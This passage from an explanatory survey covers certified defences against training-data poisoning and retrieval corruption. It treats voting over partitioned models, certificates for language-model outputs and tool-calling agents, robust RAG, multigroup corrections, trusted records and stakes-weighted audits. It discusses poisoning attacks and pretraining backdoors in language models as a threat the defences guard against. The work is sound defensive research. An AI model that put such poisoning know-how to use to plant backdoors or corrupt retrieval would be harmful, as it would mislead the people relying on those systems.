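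| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

A certificate can't exceed half the number of models, so a large certificate requires splitting the training data into many parts, which leaves each model little to learn from. Digits are easy enough to classify that this still works. With 3,000 parts, each model trains on about 20 images and is right only half the time, but their vote is right 93% of the time. On the other two datasets, splitting the data further lowered both accuracy and the median certificate.

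Certificates are much larger if the adversary can change only labels, because all the models can then learn general visual features from the whole set of images, and each model takes labels only from its own part. On CIFAR-10, this gave 89% accuracy with 1,000 parts and a median certificate of 392 changed labels.

A median does not show how well the defence protects the inputs that matter most here. Suppose the hospital splits its 100,000 records into 200 parts, and one condition has only 20 records. Those records land in about 19 parts, so about 181 models are trained without any examples of the condition. If those models' votes are spread across many labels, the lead and the certificate are both small. If they all predict the same common illness instead, the vote is 181 to 19, and the hospital gets a certificate of 81 for a wrong answer.

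Splitting the data into fewer parts would put several cases in each, but five parts can never certify more than two changes. In general, if a model needs n examples to get an input right, N examples are enough for only N/n such models, which can certify at most N/(2n) changes. This is within a constant factor of the limit that Wang and colleagues conjectured for every learner, so a better voting method may not help rare inputs much.

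*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the voting method. Another refinement adds a run-off, in which every model votes for one of the two leading answers. This can help on inputs where the votes scatter. In the 70-to-64 example, the other 66 models would also have to vote for one of the two leading answers, which could widen the lead.

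### Certificates for language models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends these votes to text. A language model generates each token from those before it, so a certificate for the fifth token means little if an adversary can change the first. The certificate for a passage is therefore the smallest of its tokens' certificates.

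A defence can guarantee stability, which means that no output token changes, or validity, which means that the adversary can't make the model produce a particular harmful output, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia, though harmless wording may change. Validity is easier to certify because the adversary must win votes for one specific text rather than for any different text.

Their largest test used an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The models' vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an adversary would need to poison at least 249 examples (0.5% of the data) to get a different valid tool call. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request,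 compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers was about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee fell to 163 examples.

Certificates for longer text were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies each of three models on people's preferences between answers, then measured how much of each response was guaranteed to survive nine changes to the training data, which is close to the most that 20 models can certify. With plain voting, this guarantee covered the first token for 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. The run-off raised that range to 42% to 62%, but the guaranteed opening of the response still averaged only about one token.

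The validity guarantee lasted longer. Against nine changes, the models would resist a given harmful response for an average of 8 or 9 tokens. This rose to more than 21 tokens if the adversary had to spread one budget over a batch of prompts, but the higher figure does not apply to an attacker who targets a single prompt.

A vote can also help where it provides no certified guarantee. In another test, an attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data, enough to reach every part. The attack that worked best on a single model succeeded 49% of the time against that model and 6% of the time against the vote.

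All of these certificates cover only fine-tuning data. The 500 tool-using models began as copies of one pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining would be in every copy. To certify an answer against the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted, a developer would need to pretrain at least 500 separate models, each on a five-hundredth of the text, and almost all of them would have to agree on the answer.

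### Certifying that an answer is right

A learner that always answers "healthy" has an unlimited stability certificate, because no amount of poisoned data changes its answer, but that answer can be wrong. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that certifies correctness. It gives each answer with a level η, and guarantees that the answer is correct if the adversary corrupted at most a share η of the data. The guarantee also assumes that one of the rules the learner considers is always right.

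Suppose the learner has 1,000 records and must decide whether a new patient is ill:

1. Among the rules that call this patient healthy, it finds the one that contradicts the fewest records. Say that it contradicts 4.
2. Among the rules that call the patient ill, the best one contradicts 31.
3. The learner answers "healthy" and certifies the answer against up to 30 false records, or 3%.

If at most 30 records are false, the true rule contradicts at most 30 records. Every rule that classifies the patient as ill contradicts at least 31, so none of them is the true rule.

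No learner with this kind of guarantee can protect more inputs. Suppose two rules give different labels to the new patient and to about 60 of the 1,000 records. An adversary allowed 30 changes can relabel half of those 60. Each rule then contradicts 30 records, and the learner cannot tell from the data which rule is correct. This is the argument from Huber's two mixtures, applied to one patient.

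The share of inputs the learner can certify depends on how tightly the data constrain the rule. For flat boundaries through evenly spread data in nine dimensions, Balcan and colleagues calculate that the learner can certify over 80% of inputs when 1% of a large dataset is false. The same formula gives about 34% in 100 dimensions and none beyond roughly 230.

Rare inputs get small certificates, but the size reflects how much data supports the answer. Suppose the 20 records for the condition in the earlier example all agree. If the learner can choose the answer for each condition separately, any rule with a different answer for this one contradicts all 20 records, so the learner certifies the right answer against 19 changes. The voting models could certify a wrong answer for the same condition against 81 changes.

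However, the learner must find the best-fitting rule exactly, which is intractable for many sets of rules. Balcan and colleagues give a fast method for flat boundaries when the inputs are well behaved and the adversary corrupts examples selected at random. A large neural network would be a poor choice even with unlimited computing time, because it can usually fit one extra example with either label. Neither label then contradicts the data, so the learner cannot certify a prediction.

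The guarantee also weakens when no rule is perfect. The adversary can then cause a mistake, but only on an input that every low-error rule would also get wrong.

### Combining retrieved documents

A single false passage can mislead a model that reads ten retrieved passages together. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) have the model answer from each passage separately, or from small groups of passages, and then combine the answers.

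For multiple-choice questions, the defence takes a vote among the answers it gets from each retrieved passage. Suppose an attacker gets one false passage into the top ten, pushing out the tenth genuine one. If the nine remaining passages favour the right answer by 6 votes to 2, with one abstention, the false passage's single vote can't change the result. With several false passages, the right answer is guaranteed to win only if its lead among the remaining genuine passages exceeds the number of false ones.

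Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" should count as the same answer. One method extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those above a threshold. The model then answers from the remaining keywords, without the passages. To compute a certificate, the program finds which keywords the attacker could push over the threshold, generates every answer that could result, and takes the worst.

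Most tests used one malicious passage among ten. On questions about recent news, accuracy was 71%, compared with 69% when the model read everything together. For 38% of the questions, the answer would provably stay correct whatever the malicious passage contained. The success rate of known attacks fell from more than 90% to about 10%. The provable figure is much lower because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

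The method must fail when malicious passages outnumber the genuine ones that contain useful information. Xiang and colleagues point out that a person reading only those passages couldn't do better. The method can fail even when most of the retrieved passages are genuine, because few of them may contain the answer. For example, the minimum width of an escape stair may appear in only one passage of the building regulations, so two forged passages that give the same false width would outnumber it.

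Newer methods combine passages with less computation but still require some form of majority. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) turns small subsets of the retrieved texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and picks a subset that lies close to more than half of the others. This requires more than half of the subsets to be free of poison. With pairs drawn from ten texts, the method can tolerate two poisoned texts, which leave 28 of the 45 pairs clean, but not three, which leave only 21. With groups of three, it can tolerate only one.

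With 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, their system answered correctly 71% of the time on one dataset and gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time. Their theorem limits how far poison can move the embedding of the combined text, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, instead remove suspicious documents. They measure how each document shifts the internal state of a second language model, subtract what all the documents have in common, and discard those far from the majority. Their guarantee requires that fewer than half the documents are poisoned and that the poisoned ones shift the internal state differently from genuine ones. They don't claim that every false document shifts it differently.

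In the attack on fact-checking agents, a handful of planted items supplied most of the evidence that one agent retrieved. This casts doubt on Tan and colleagues' argument that poisoning a large share of the retrieved texts would require too many resources from an attacker.

### Protecting groups from errors elsewhere

A vote limits the effect of each false record on one input. An analyst may care more about whether errors in one group's data spread to another group. For example, a few flipped labels in one half of the population could change the predictions for the other half when the learner chose between "always 0" and "always 1".

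*Multigroup Robustness*, where Hu and colleagues give this example, defines a guarantee against such spillovers. The analyst first lists the groups to protect, which may overlap. Let p(x) be the prediction for x after training on n clean records, and p′(x) the prediction after training on the corrupted ones. For every listed group C, the guarantee is

|E[(p(x) − p′(x)) · 1(x ∈ C)]| ≤ L + A + s.

The left side is the change in the group's average prediction, multiplied by the group's share of the population. L is the net change in the number of positive labels in the group, divided by n. A is the number of records the adversary added to or removed from the group, also divided by n, and s is a small allowance. Corruption outside the group does not appear on the right side.

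With a few separate groups, an analyst could simply train one model per group. That becomes wasteful with many overlapping groups, and each model loses whatever the other groups' data could have taught it. Hu and colleagues instead correct an ordinary model after training:

1. Train any model on all the data.
2. For each listed group, compare the average prediction with the average label in the same data, and multiply the gap by the group's share of the data.
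3. If the result exceeds a tolerance t for some group, move every prediction in that group by t towards the labels.
4. Repeat until no group exceeds the tolerance.

Each correction lowers the model's average squared error on the data by at least t², so the process stops after at most 1/t² corrections. False labels elsewhere can still distort the first model, but the corrections bring each group's average prediction close to the average of that group's own labels. Hu and colleagues also prove that any useful algorithm with their guarantee must match every listed group's average in this way.

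They tested the method on US census data, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. In one experiment, they changed the labels of White men from low to high income. Logistic regression and a small neural network then became increasingly biased about White women and about Black men and women, whose records were intact. In another, they added only false records of White men to harm predictions for White women, and even a small number of copies of these records did so. The corrected models kept a low bias in both experiments and lost no accuracy.

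These experiments are better evidence than the theorem is that the method works on datasets of ordinary size. With 100 groups and a tolerance of 1%, the theorem requires about 260 million records. It then allows s to be about 4%. That is too loose to protect a group that makes up 2% of the population, because reversing every prediction in that group would change the left side by only 2%.

The guarantee also applies only to the group's average, so a model could satisfy it while being too optimistic about half of the group and too pessimistic about the other half.

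The most serious limit is that the bound grows with corruption inside the group. If half of the hospital's records on the rare disease are false, the bound allows the average prediction for those patients to move by half or more. The corrections could even make predictions worse by pulling a model that had learned something true from other patients towards the group's false labels.

An adversary who targets the smallest group has this advantage. Konstantinov and Lampert prove a lower bound on unfairness that grows as the corruption rate divided by the minority's share. They also prove a version for equal opportunity, which requires that people who deserve a positive decision get one equally often in both groups. This version depends instead on the share of the population who belong to the minority and deserve a positive decision, so it can matter even when the minority is fairly large.

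Suppose the minority makes up 10% of the population and a fifth of each group qualifies for a loan, so qualified members of the minority are 2% of everyone. In problems built to be hard, an adversary with a 1% budget can, with probability at least one half, add at least 22 percentage points to the gap between the groups' approval rates for qualified people. The resulting model is still as accurate as possible, so checking overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

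*On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) gives a more hopeful result for learners that may randomise their decisions. If the groups must receive positive decisions at equal rates, the adversary can reduce such a learner's accuracy only by an amount of the order of the corruption rate, which is the best possible even without a fairness requirement. For equal opportunity, the loss is of the order of the square root of the corruption rate. At a 1% corruption rate, these losses are about 1% and 10%, ignoring constants. For some other definitions of fairness, the loss may not shrink as the corruption rate falls.

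### Trusted records and weighted sources

When most of a group's records are false, the analyst needs information from outside the dataset. "Learning from Untrusted Data" (Charikar et al., 2017) describes semi-verified learning, in which a few records are known to be true and most of the rest may be false. Even a small trusted set can make robust estimation possible when the other records alone would not. A closely related approach uses the unreliable data to produce a short list of candidate answers, one of which is near the truth. The analyst can then use trusted records to choose the right one.

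In the hospital example, half of the 2,000 records on the rare disease recommend one treatment and half recommend another. If the right treatment is the same for every patient, a single verified record on that disease shows which half is true. An analyst who verifies 100 records at random can expect only two to concern the disease, and would need about 5,000 checks to expect even one record on a condition that appears once in 5,000 records. Trusted data therefore protect rare groups best when the analyst collects them separately for each group.

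Verifying individual records is expensive, so analysts often rely on the reputation of the source. The crudest way to do this is Chaudhuri and colleagues' rule of ignoring every record whose corruption rate is above some cutoff. They also derive a smoother rule for averages of bounded values, in which a record's weight falls linearly to zero as its known corruption rate rises. In their preliminary tests on artificial data, smooth weights sometimes did better than a cutoff.

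Retrieval systems can weight sources too. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a method called RAGRank that adds a source's authority to the score used to choose which documents the model reads. This could help where a vote fails, since one official regulation should count for more than five anonymous pages. But Xiang and colleagues don't treat a document's rank or date as reliable, because attackers can manipulate both. Counting each website once wouldn't be enough either, because the Pravda network had about 150 sites.

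Because a trusted source is an attractive target, the analyst can cap each source's weight within each group. If no laboratory supplies more than 5% of the weight on the rare disease, an attacker has to control at least ten laboratories to reach half of that weight. The cap has to apply within the group because a laboratory that supplies 2% of all records could still supply every record on the disease. Where only one laboratory tests for the disease, the cap is impossible, so the hospital has to check that laboratory's work.

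### Audits weighted by stakes

Suppose one record in 10,000 is false and an auditor checks records at random. The chance that n checks all miss the false records is (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 checks. If the auditor knows that all the false records are in a particular 1% of the data, the corruption rate there is 1% and about 300 checks are enough. Finding corruption with 95% probability takes about 3/p checks, where p is the corruption rate in the records being sampled.

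Concentrating corruption on high-stakes records makes an attack more damaging, but also easier to find if the auditor knows where to look. An auditor who knows only how much harm an error in each record would do can sample records with probability proportional to that harm. The chance that each check finds a false record is then the false records' share of the total potential harm. If that share is 1%, about 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, however few there are.

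In a large dataset with the hospital's proportions, 2% of records concern the rare disease, and an error on one of them does 100 times as much harm as any other error. As before, one record in 10,000 is false.

| How the auditor picks records | All false records concern the disease | All false records concern other patients |
|---|---|---|
| At random | About 30,000 checks | About 30,000 checks |
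| In proportion to stakes | About 890 | About 89,000 |
| Only records on the disease | About 600 | Never finds one |

Weighting by stakes finds the harmful corruption about 34 times faster but the less harmful corruption three times slower. An auditor who is unsure about the stakes can choose half of the records by each method, which needs at most twice as many checks as the better method alone.

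Audits can also establish a cap on the local rate, like the one that limited the adversary's damage in the earlier calculations. If 300 random checks within a group find nothing false, the auditor can be 95% confident that the group's local rate is below 1%. Auditing 100 groups this way takes 30,000 checks, as many as the single global audit.

These numbers assume that auditors recognise every false record they check. If they notice only one in five, they need five times as many checks. If they never notice a certain kind of false record, more checks of the same sort won't help. Ordinary tax audits had a similar weakness, since they rarely uncovered money hidden abroad.

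| Defence | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition and vote | The adversary makes fewer changes than about half the lead | The answer to this input stays the same, right or wrong | Many models, lower accuracy, and weak or misleading certificates on rare inputs |
| Certified-correct learner | One of the rules considered is always right, and false records stay below the certified share | The answer to this input is right | An exact search over rules, and few certified inputs in high dimensions |
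| Separate answers from retrieved passages | Useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones | A minimum answer quality, but only for some questions | Several model calls per question |
| Multigroup correction | The analyst can list the groups in advance | Corruption elsewhere barely moves a group's average prediction | Very large datasets for a useful guarantee on small groups |
| Trusted records | Verified records are true and cover the group | In some problems, a good answer even when most other records are false | Expert time for every group |
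| Source weighting | The analyst knows roughly how reliable each source is | Near-optimal error for simple averages | Trusted sources become targets, and rare groups may lose their only source |
| Stakes-weighted audit | The auditor knows the stakes and recognises false records | A 95% chance of finding corruption that holds a share s of the stakes, in about 3/s checks | Skilled checking, and slower detection of low-stakes errors |
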